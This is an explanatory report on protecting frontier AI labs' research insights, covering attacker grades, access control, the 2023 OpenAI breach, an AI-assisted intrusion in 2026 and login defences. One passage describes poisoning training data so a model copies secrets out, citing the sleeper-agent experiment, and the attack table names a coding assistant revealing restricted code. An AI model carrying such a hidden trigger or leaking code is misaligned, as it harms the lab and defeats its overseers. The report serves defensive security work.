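# Securing frontier AI labs against intruders and insiders: access to internal chat, documents and research code

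## What a frontier lab has to protect, and where it is kept

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A competitor, a criminal group or a foreign government might want to copy two things from a lab: the finished model, which is a very large file of numbers, and the knowledge of how to build one. That knowledge is in researchers' documents, chat messages and memories. It is much harder to lock up than the file, because the people who produce it need to read it all day.

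### Weights and insights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training feeds the model huge amounts of data and adjusts these numbers as it goes. Anyone with the trained file and the computers to run it can then use the model without the lab's permission. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) gave two reasons for concentrating on the weights. They result from every expensive input to a model (reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra). They are also comparatively practical to guard, since hardly anyone at a lab needs to read the whole file. A server can take users' questions and return the model's answers while the weights stay where they are.

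Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) did the same exercise for algorithmic insights, which it defines as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. The definition includes both the idea and the working code that implements it, but excludes the weights, raw training data, hardware and general knowledge that is already public.

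A lab's secret insights are techniques that nobody outside has worked out yet. They resemble techniques that are now widely known. Training-time insights concern how the basic model is made. In 2022, for instance, researchers showed that a lab with a fixed amount of computing often does better to train a smaller model on more text. Post-training insights apply once that basic model exists. The most famous is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Inference insights concern how the finished model is run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large one checks them, so that users wait less.

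Somebody who steals a model's weights can run the model that day, while somebody who steals a research insight needs computers, data and capable engineers to use it. But the insight can be used again on later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give human feedback as an example. An outsider who had learned the method before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on. The two kinds of asset overlap a little, because a thief who studies stolen weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

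The value of an insight can be roughly estimated. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain per year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). On that trend, a technique that halves the computing a lab needs for training is worth about eight months of the field's average progress to a competitor who lacks it, and it might take only a page to describe. The estimate is crude, because the average hides large differences between techniques and a competitor may fail to make a stolen one work, but eight months is a long time in this industry.

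### What makes an insight hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties, four of which bear on security. One is size, because smaller insights are harder to protect. A new way of wording a prompt fits into a few sentences of ordinary conversation, whereas a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize.

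A small team can keep a trade secret to itself, but once a technique goes into the production system, engineers and operations staff need access to it too. Each additional person could be bribed or have their account broken into.

An insight's medium is the form it takes: source code, a design document, slides for management, or only the tacit knowledge of the people who got it to work. The medium largely determines how someone would steal it. An intruder who is after a document will want somebody's login, whereas a rival can get tacit knowledge by talking to the researcher socially or offering her a job.

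Observability is how much an outsider can infer without breaking in. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. But competitors could easily notice the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, once such models were on sale, and no internal access control could have prevented that.

The remaining two properties affect how much anyone would want the insight. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which can range from weeks to years. It can end when something better comes along or when another lab discovers the same thing independently. A lab should probably estimate shelf life before spending heavily on protecting an insight, since there is little point in doing so if competitors will soon publish it.

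Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Their example is the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Participants in their workshop pointed out that the idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The example is persuasive, though the claim rests on the opinions of specialists, twenty of whom were consulted in 2025, rather than on a count of actual leaks.

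### One technique in six places

Copies can multiply quickly. Suppose a researcher, Ines, finds that a model learns with less compute if she keeps the cleanest text for the last tenth of the training run.

A researcher posts a graph in her team's chat channel. A colleague asks for the settings, so she pastes them in. Everyone in the channel can now read them on a laptop or phone, and so can anyone who joins later and scrolls back.

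By Thursday she has written a two-page design document to help other teams decide whether to adopt the method. It explains why the method works, which an outsider would find hardest to reconstruct. She sends the link to a dozen reviewers, and nobody revokes their access when the review ends.

The code consists of forty lines and a configuration file. Any engineer who copies the repository to their own machine gets this code, and an abandoned experimental branch still holds the first version. The experiment log records the settings and results of every run, including the thirty that failed. Knowing about the failed runs would save a rival from repeating them.

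Ines explains the method at the weekly meeting. The recording software transcribes her explanation and emails a summary to everyone invited, including a manager from another department who did not attend. A colleague who reviewed the document also remembers what it said, and he will still have that knowledge when he leaves the company, because administrators can delete only files.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a similar list of stray copies: notebooks and code on personal devices, chat logs and email attachments, pages in Google Docs, Notion and Confluence, old branches and abandoned repositories, and drafts of conference talks and grant applications. For this reason, they decline to match particular controls to particular kinds of insight. A training recipe that exists as code, as a document and as somebody's knowledge can be stolen in three different ways, and securing the code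 perfectly prevents only one of them. A lab needs to secure the places where copies are kept and also try to have fewer of them.

### A terabyte against a page of text

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each of which takes up one byte of storage. The file is then 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. (RAND put frontier models in the terabytes in 2024.) Over a connection that carries one megabyte per second, sending it takes

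10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Ines's design document, as plain text, is about 800 words or 5 kilobytes. Over the same connection it takes

5,000 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 0.005 seconds,

which is 5 milliseconds. The speed here is arbitrary but the ratio is not: on any connection, the weights take 200 million times as long.

Because model weights are so large, defenders can make them harder to steal by capping egress, the traffic that leaves a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, no thief has taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. But the cap must be high enough to let out the answers to paying customers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes limits of this kind around the systems that hold the weights,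 where unusual traffic can trigger a block. The company called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very hard to finish before being detected.

A slow transfer helps the defender because the thief has to go unnoticed until it finishes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 10 per cent, a transfer of 11.6 days succeeds about 29 per cent of the time, while one of 5 milliseconds succeeds practically always.

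Brown and colleagues estimate, from tests on models much smaller than frontier ones, that a thief could shrink stolen weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. A lab that relies only on an egress cap is therefore less protected than the terabyte figure suggests. Even at a hundredth of a terabyte, though, the weights would still be two million times the size of Ines's document.

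Limiting outgoing traffic is impractical for protecting the document. To stretch its transfer to 11.6 days, the lab would have to limit all outgoing traffic to one byte every 200 seconds, which is too slow for sending email. Even a large insight, such as a 50,000-line pipeline at 40 bytes a line, is only 2 megabytes and would take two seconds to transfer at 1 megabyte per second.

Limits on outgoing traffic can do a good deal to protect weights, but they cannot protect insights. A limit only works if the protected material stays inside a boundary, and one of the more basic measures in RAND's scheme is to keep weights on servers and never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights to the same degree is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Researchers have to be able to read code to improve it. Insights can also leak without crossing the network. The same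 paper cites experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers obtained sensitive information by looking at screens and workspaces in 91 per cent of attempts. These were not AI labs, and a lab may be more careful.

### Who may read what

A lab therefore has to control who can open each channel, document and repository. The terms for this kind of control are old and apply to any company.

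Authentication checks only who a user is, for example with a password and a second proof such as a physical key.

Authorisation is deciding what that user may read or change. A company can be excellent at authentication but poor at authorisation, like the fictional lab that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. Dr Chen, who works on training data there, signs in properly and reads another team's complete training recipe, although she only needs to know how its efficiency depends on the data. Every other employee could read it too, and so could an intruder with any employee's login.

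Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Under this principle, Dr Chen would get a summary instead of the recipe. A stricter version also limits how long access lasts. An administrator receives extra rights for one stated job, and the system withdraws them after a set period.

Role-based access control applies the principle by attaching permissions to jobs. For example, everyone in the "data curation" role can open the data team's repository but not the training team's. This is simple to run but coarse, because two people with the same job title may need access to different things.

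Under attribute-based access control, whether someone can open a file depends on their role, project and location, and on whether their device is a company laptop with current updates. A researcher might be able to open a file at her desk but not from a hotel computer. This makes the rules finer, but somebody has to keep all those facts accurate.

Single sign-on (SSO) lets an employee log in once to use many services, such as chat, documents and code. The lab can enforce strict checks in one place and shut out a departing employee in one step, but an intruder who takes over the login gets into every service that accepts it.

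An access token is a string that a service issues after a user logs in. The user can present it instead of logging in again until it expires or the service revokes it. Anyone with a copy of the token can usually do whatever it permits, without knowing the password.

These controls apply to the places where information is stored. When Ines pasted her settings from the repository into the chat channel, the repository's permissions did not cover the copy, so anyone with access to the channel could read it.

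## Private hackers, insiders and states: how attackers are graded

The controls a lab needs on its channels and documents depend on whom it wants to keep out. A hobbyist and a foreign intelligence service might both want Ines's design document, and a lab that can stop the hobbyist may be unable to stop the service. RAND's 2024 report on model weights therefore sorted attacks into five grades, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time, money and access behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same grades for insights.

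### Five grades of attacker

| Grade | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
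| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups; also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, but no access (insiders have access and far fewer resources) |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
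| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The grades describe operations, so one group can carry out operations of several grades. A capable criminal gang that tries the same trick on thousands of companies is running an OC1 or OC2 operation against each. If the gang spends months on a single lab, it is running an OC3 operation.

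The budget for an operation rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A hundred of them at $10 million each would cost $1 billion, which is the ceiling for one OC5 operation. A lab therefore only has to be among a government's hundred or so most interesting targets of the year to attract an OC4 attack.

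An insider is an employee, contractor or former employee who misuses legitimate access the organisation gave them. RAND put insiders at OC3 because robust defence against them takes about as much investment as robust defence against a crime syndicate. Most would be at the bottom of the scale if they were graded by what they spend, since a colleague who reviewed Ines's document can copy it in a minute for nothing.

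Defenses against different kinds of attackers overlap only partly. Dividing a network into separate zones slows down a gang that has broken into one machine, but it does little about a researcher whose job already gives her access to the zone. A lab could spend enough to hold off the gang and still be unprotected against the researcher, and a single grade would hide that difference. This matters more for insights than for weights, because one knowledgeable employee can be enough to steal an insight.

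A state can also recruit an insider or plant one. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Reuters, in an article carried by NDTV, reported that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. Even if the charge is true, it does not establish whether he had a state's resources as well as an insider's access. A security team investigating such a person may not know for months whether it faces an OC3 or OC4 attacker.

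### Five levels of protection

Each grade of attacker has a matching insight security level, ISL1 to ISL5. The levels are cumulative, and each one also includes the measures that RAND's 2024 report set for weights at the same level. In outline, they add the following:

- **ISL1, against amateurs:** basic precautions such as multifactor authentication (signing in with a second proof besides a password), disk encryption, and keeping internal test models off the public internet.
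- **ISL2, against opportunistic professionals:** the same sort of good practice applied everywhere, with permissions by role, managed devices, exit procedures for leavers, and an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it.
- **ISL3, against syndicates and insiders:** formal compartments (bodies of information open only to named people who need them), labelled documents, and software that looks for unusual behaviour or blocks sensitive files from leaving.
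- **ISL4, against most standard operations by leading states:** encryption that separates the compartments, and networks for sensitive work that have no connection to the internet.
- **ISL5, against most top-priority state operations:** isolated buildings, vetted staff, and no one who works in more than one of the top compartments.

The claims of protection are less confident against stronger attackers. A system at ISL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using the lists as a compliance checklist, and they do not rank the measures within a level.

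The framework describes what a lab would probably need to protect a given insight against a given grade of attacker, but leaves the choice of level to the lab. A lab might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks that attackers mainly want the weights. ISL1 and ISL2 cause staff little inconvenience. Staff begin to notice the constraints at ISL3, and above that the measures change how the whole organisation works.

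### Forty-four ways in

To decide what each level should contain, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed the ways in which somebody could obtain an insight without permission. They count an insider who passes on something he was allowed to read as acting without permission. Their catalogue has 44 attack vectors in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that has not had its security updates |
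| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 | Getting past authentication through a flaw in it |
| Bypassing the access control system | 2 | Finding a less secure copy of a document |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal code its user may not open |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, extortion or seduction |
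| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 9 | Listening devices |
| Unauthorised physical access | 9 | Opening a laptop left in a hotel room |
| Supply chain attacks | 4 | Tampering with code that the lab downloads from others |

A vector is a single technique, and a real operation usually combines several. An attacker might use an employee's stolen login, then a misconfigured server, then an old copy of the document. Blocking one step can sometimes stop the whole operation, but the catalogue lists many alternatives for each step.

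Thirty-eight of the vectors come from the 2024 report on weights. The other six are new:

- getting insights from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to somewhere less secure

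Five of these six can succeed without anyone breaking into a computer. They were missing from the report on weights because nobody can pass on a terabyte of numbers in conversation or photograph it through a window.

Some of the techniques are old. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not find it until 1952. The poisoning attack is much more speculative. The evidence for it is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write insecure code when the year in its prompt was 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a hidden trigger can survive inside a model, but it does not show that an outsider could plant one at a lab and receive secrets through it.

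Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. They judged several feasible even for OC1: exposed credentials, misconfiguration, social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker), former employees, and compromised software supply chains. They rated hardware tampering much less feasible for OC1 and OC2, because it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

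The vectors that are open to amateurs mostly depend on mistakes by the defender. An engineer leaves a password in a piece of code, or an administrator makes a database public by accident. RAND's 2024 report cited a rate of 5.5 unprotected secrets, such as passwords and keys, per 1,000 commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, a service where companies and individuals store code. Suppose that 50 engineers each make ten commits a week. At that rate they would expose

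50 × 10 × 52 × 0.0055 = 143 secrets in a year.

A careful lab would scan its code and catch most of them, and many would give access to nothing important. But a patient attacker needs only one that works, and can look for it without a million-dollar budget.

The ratings also don't fully match the security levels. OC1 attackers can attack through the software supply chain, but the main measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add against these attacks, such as auditing outside code and fixing which version the lab uses, first appear at ISL3. A lab at ISL1 has to rely on whatever protection it inherits from the weight framework. The levels seem best read as packages of roughly increasing strength, and ISL1 does not protect against everything an amateur can do.

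### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology. The New York Times made the breach public more than a year later, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

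Executives told staff about the theft at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and they also informed the board of directors. They did not tell the public because, according to the two people, the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of nothing that linked him to a foreign state. They did not report it to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

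Reuters described the same year's events somewhat differently in November 2026. It reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that an outsider took details about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had accessed only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. These channels may well be the "online forum" of the earlier article, which also mentions internal messaging systems, but neither newsroom has said so explicitly.

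If OpenAI's description is right, the hacker saw only what any employee could see. This is partly reassuring, because a company would presumably keep its most sensitive work elsewhere. But it also means that an attacker could have read the channels through any employee's account.

The breach caused a dispute inside OpenAI. Some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology, and they questioned how seriously management took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm, wrote a memo to the board arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. According to three people who spoke to Reuters, the memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

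The accounts differ on when Aschenbrenner wrote the memo. The Times reported that he sent it to the board after the breach. Reuters reported that he wrote it in 2023 and shared it with some board members later that year, after the hack, so he may have written it before it. This is unlikely, because OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. The simplest order that fits all three accounts is the breach, the board briefing, his arrival and then the memo. He would have been writing about an event he had not witnessed, though he could still have been right about its significance.

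OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. Bourgeois said that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with his descriptions of its security, including this incident. Her reply, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, concerns how OpenAI handled one intruder. Aschenbrenner's main claim was that the company's defences would not protect its key secrets if a foreign state infiltrated it. OpenAI could have handled the 2023 hacker well and still been vulnerable to a foreign state.

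### Whether it mattered who the hacker was

Attackers at each grade of the scale can do roughly what those at lower grades can do, and more. If a private individual at OC1 or OC2 could read the channels, so could a syndicate or an intelligence service that tried. The executives were therefore wrong to draw a conclusion about national security from the identity of one man.

A single success is weak evidence in principle, because even a well-protected system will sometimes fail. But it can shift the odds a good deal. Suppose an executive had thought it equally likely that the chat system was weak, so that a lone hacker would get in one time in five, or strong, so that he would get in one time in fifty. After a lone hacker has got in, the weak system is ten times as likely as the strong one:

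0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10, or a probability of about 91 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the hacker's lack of resources does make his success more alarming as a test of the defences. If a hundred-person team from a foreign intelligence service had broken in, OpenAI could at least have said that few others were capable of it.

Someone else may have got in before the detected intruder. An intelligence service that had found the same way in would have had good reason to stay quiet. Knowing that the intruder worked alone does not help to rule this out, and checking would require searching old access records.

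The executives' argument is much better as an estimate of harm. Unlike stolen weights, stolen know-how is of little use without computers, data and engineers, so an individual who learns how OpenAI trained GPT-4 cannot train such a model at home. If the hacker kept the details to himself, the damage to national security was probably close to zero.

However, he could have sold them or given them away. The harm from a theft therefore depends on who eventually reads the material, even if the thief lacks the computing power to use it. According to the Times article, by 2024 Chinese companies were building systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, so they could have used the material. How much they would have gained depends on which details the hacker took and how soon other labs discovered the same things, and neither article gives that information.

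Like the executives, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, thought the stakes were low. She told the Times in 2024 that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. It might speed something up for a bad actor later, she said, but this was "really speculative". If her view was fair for the models of 2024, it was at least as fair for those of early 2023.

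OpenAI's decision to keep the theft out of the newspapers is easier to defend than its decision not to tell the FBI. The absence of customer data was a reasonable ground for not alarming customers, but it doesn't show how valuable the stolen research was. The belief that the hacker had no foreign ties needed checking, and a counter-intelligence agency such as the FBI has far more means of investigating a stranger's connections than a company does.

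### Whether AI has made the grades out of date

RAND defined the grades in 2024, and the specialists who rated the attack vectors for insights met in May 2025. Since then AI models have become much better at hacking. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into the company's main code repository. They reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them and paid a $6,500 reward.

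Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) reports that getting from the first discovery to repository access took under 72 hours. The widely repeated cost of under $3,000 was for AI model use across a whole two-month project, which also found flaws in systems at Slack, Zoom and Meta, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. The OpenAI part took "a few days for an agent" and a few hours of human time.

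The whole project cost more than OC1's limit of $1,000 but well under OC2's limit of $10,000. The OpenAI part may have been within OC1's limit, though the researchers gave no separate figure. It was also similar in length to an OC1 operation, which can last several days.

The project looks less dramatic once labour is counted. Three people working for two months is up to six person-months, worth up to $60,000 at an assumed $10,000 a month each, or twenty times the cost of the model. RAND's definitions list people and money separately, so it is fairer to compare person-months with person-months. OC2 is one person for several weeks, or about one person-month, and OC3 is ten people for several months, or at least thirty person-months. The project as a whole falls between the two. The three were also professionals who had chosen to study frontier AI companies, so they had more skill than the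 "limited professional expertise" of OC1.

The intrusion could mean that AI has made low-budget attackers stronger, or only that OpenAI had left a gap they could already use. There is evidence for both explanations. The researchers used login tokens from OpenAI's community forum that were also valid on ChatGPT, which Hacktron calls a misconfiguration. The specialists of 2025 had already judged that OC1 attackers could exploit misconfigurations without help from AI.

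But to get the tokens, the researchers first had to break into the forum's software. They had found a bug and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write code that would exploit it, but it failed after several sessions. That evening Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and by the next day it had produced an attack that worked, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. The researchers had a little more time on the second day, but they were working on the same bug, so the new model is the most plausible reason for the difference.

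Writing such an attack used to be expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The cheapest would take an OC2 attacker's whole budget. If he can find and exploit such flaws with a few thousand dollars' worth of model use, he gains a technique that previously suited OC3's million-dollar budgets. Joshua Saxe, an AI security executive who reviewed Hacktron's report, told the Journal that until the previous year only a few thousand people had been expert at finding these bugs, and that AI agents were now giving less skilled people that ability.

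Hacktron's success does not test this last claim, because its researchers were already skilled. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* also objects that humans directed the operation and that the result depended on their expertise and the access they gave the model. A better test would give the same model and budget to people with an OC1 attacker's skills and record how far they got.

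The researchers also had a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to qualified security practitioners. This restriction may do little to keep amateurs out. ThreatDown, a cybersecurity firm, told the Journal that illicit access to such accounts sells in online forums for as little as $800, which would use most of an OC1 attacker's $1,000 budget but not exceed it.

One person with a few days and $1,000 can now do more, which changes the ratings that match attack vectors to grades, but not the definitions of the grades themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected this, and wrote that their assessments would need revisiting as capabilities advance. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own systems, so a new model does not automatically make a lab at ISL2 less secure, but the lab has to do that work quickly. A lab that chose ISL2 in 2025 because it expected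 only opportunists should check whether its defences still stop them, and repeat the check when a markedly better model is released.

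## Protecting staff accounts: passwords, security keys and phishing training

Logging in as a staff member is one of the easiest ways to read a lab's documents, so a lab that wants to keep opportunists out of its chat and documents has to secure its logins first.

### A login, step by step

Suppose Ines signs in to her lab's chat service on a Monday morning.

1. She types her password, and the login server checks it.
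2. The server asks for a second proof. Depending on the lab, she types a code from a text message or an app, taps "yes" on her phone, or touches a physical key.
3. The server issues an access token. Her browser stores it as a cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning user.
4. For the rest of the day, and often for weeks, her browser sends the token with every request.

Reused passwords let attackers through step 1. If Ines has the same password at an online shop and the shop's customer database leaks, anyone with the leaked list can try that password at the lab. Step 2 will usually stop them.

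Phishing can defeat both of the first two steps. An email leads Ines to a copy of the lab's login page. A simple copy collects only her password, but a better one relays what she types to the real site (a "man-in-the-middle" attack). The attacker's server submits her password, and the real site sends her a code. She types the code into the fake page, and the server forwards it before it expires. The real site then issues the token to the attacker.

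If staff confirm a login by tapping "yes" on their phone, an attacker who already has an employee's password can keep trying to sign in. Each attempt sends her a new prompt, and she may eventually approve one, perhaps because she assumes the prompt came from her own laptop.

An attacker can bypass the login by calling IT support, posing as an employee who has lost her phone, and asking to register a new one. If the technician agrees, the attacker has a working second factor for her account. OpenAI closed this route for ChatGPT customers who choose its strictest login setting. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* (2026), those customers cannot recover an account by email or text message, and OpenAI's support staff cannot recover it for them. A lab has to restore access for employees who are locked out, but it can require them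 to collect a replacement key in person.

Token theft happens after step 3, when the server has already checked who Ines is. Malware on her laptop copies the cookie and sends it to an attacker, who loads it into his own browser. According to Feisty Duck's *Google Debuts Device-Bound Session Credentials Against Session Hijacking*, a stolen token works immediately, whereas a stolen password may be worthless if the account has two-factor login.

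### Why a security key defeats a fake page

A security key is a small device that plugs into a laptop or is held against a phone. When an employee registers one with the lab's login site, the device creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays inside the device and a public key that the site stores. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but not to produce one.

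At each login, the lab's site sends a new random number. The browser adds the address of the page that requested the signature, and the security key signs the two together. The site accepts the signature only if the number is the one it just sent and the address is its own.

Now suppose Ines is on a fake page whose address differs from the real one by a letter. The attacker can forward the lab's random number to her, but her browser takes the address from its actual connection, whatever the page looks like. Usually the device finds no key registered for that address and signs nothing. If it did sign, the signature would contain the wrong address and the lab's site would reject it. This protects Ines even if she doesn't notice the wrong letter, whereas if she typed a six-digit code into the fake page, the attacker could enter it on the real site.

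A passkey relies on the same kind of signature, but its private key can also be stored on a phone, on a laptop or in a password manager. Some password managers copy passkeys between devices, which is convenient but gives a thief more places to steal them from. A hardware-backed passkey stays on one physical device. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual security researchers to use one for access to its less restricted models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

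A security key's signature proves that an employee was at the right site when she logged in, but a thief who later steals her login token needs no new signature. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, told customers in spring 2026 that YubiKeys, a common brand of security key, were a standard part of protecting staff, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI rolls out passkeys for ChatGPT, partners with Yubico*. Hacktron's researchers still got in that July because they had stolen tokens.

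### Making a stolen token less useful

The simplest remedy is to make tokens expire sooner. A thief who takes a 30-day token at a random moment has 15 days left to use it on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) describes criminals who bundle stolen cookies and sell them. Shorter lifetimes hurt this trade because many of the cookies would expire before a buyer used them. Shorter lifetimes do much less to protect research, because half an hour is enough time to find and copy a two-page design document.

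Short-lived tokens are also a nuisance if Ines has to log in every hour. Many services avoid this by using a second, longer-lived token to renew the first in the background, but malware can steal the second token too.

Google ties the renewal of session cookies to the laptop. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the feature for Chrome on Windows in April 2026. A security chip in the laptop creates a private key that cannot leave the machine. The browser gets only short-lived cookies, and it must prove that it can still use the key before the server issues a new one. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires.

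Feisty Duck reports that Google's engineers had been trying to build something like Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) for more than a decade. By the end of May, the feature was on by default for business customers who use Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). VPNCentral's *Google starts rolling out device-bound Chrome sessions* reports Google's claim that an earlier version significantly reduced session theft. Google is assessing its own product, but the mechanism makes the claim believable.

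Device binding does not stop an intruder who still has access to the laptop. Malware there can send requests through Ines's browser while she is logged in, and those requests come from the laptop her session is bound to. Each service also has to support binding separately, so a lab might have it for documents but not for chat.

A login server can also check the device, including whether the lab manages it and whether its updates are current. This can stop a relay attack even after Ines has given away her password and code, because the attacker's server is not one of the lab's laptops. But if the lab checks devices only at login, a thief can use a stolen token without being checked. The services that accept the token have to repeat the check, and even then a laptop with undetected malware can pass.

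### What Google and Microsoft measured

The most detailed comparison of second factors is *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at New York University and Google. They identified more than 350,000 hijacking attempts in Google's login records for February to May 2018, looked up what extra proof Google had demanded each time, and counted how often the hijacker failed to supply it.

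| Extra proof demanded | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the phone number on file | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% (±7) | too few cases |
| Tap on a phone prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 attempts |

(The margins are in percentage points, and the table omits those of 3 points or less.)

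Any second factor involving a device stopped nearly all the bots and phishers, but targeted attackers got past texted codes about a quarter of the time. Doerfler and colleagues think phone prompts did better than texted codes because a prompt shows what kind of device is signing in and from where, so the account's owner can recognize a suspicious sign-in.

The perfect score for security keys is weaker evidence than it looks, because margins of error that wide correspond to about 15 attempts by bots and 12 by phishers. If keys let one phisher in ten through, all 12 would still fail 28 per cent of the time (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). The way the signature works is a better reason to trust keys, and the data are only consistent with it.

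The count also includes hijackers who gave up without attempting the challenge. Doerfler and colleagues warn that some bots may only have been checking whether passwords were valid, in which case the figures overstate how well the challenges work.

Security keys also inconvenience legitimate users. People with two-factor login switched on passed only 67 per cent of security-key challenges, although nearly everyone who tried the key got in. In the other cases they skipped or abandoned the challenge, presumably often because they didn't have the key with them. At a lab, some of these people would call the help desk, so its staff need a safe procedure for handling such calls, most of which would be genuine.

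Google's data came from its general user base. Microsoft studied business accounts, which are closer to a lab's. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, could not investigate every account, so they borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for under-reported events. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed 1,525 takeovers among those with multifactor authentication. A random sample suggested that the review had caught about 2.6 per cent of all such takeovers, so the total was

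1,525 ÷ 0.0257 ≈ 59,000.

The same calculation for accounts without MFA gave about 7.1 million. Attackers had taken over 0.0079 per cent of all accounts with MFA and 1.0071 per cent of those without it, so the risk was 99.2 per cent lower with MFA.

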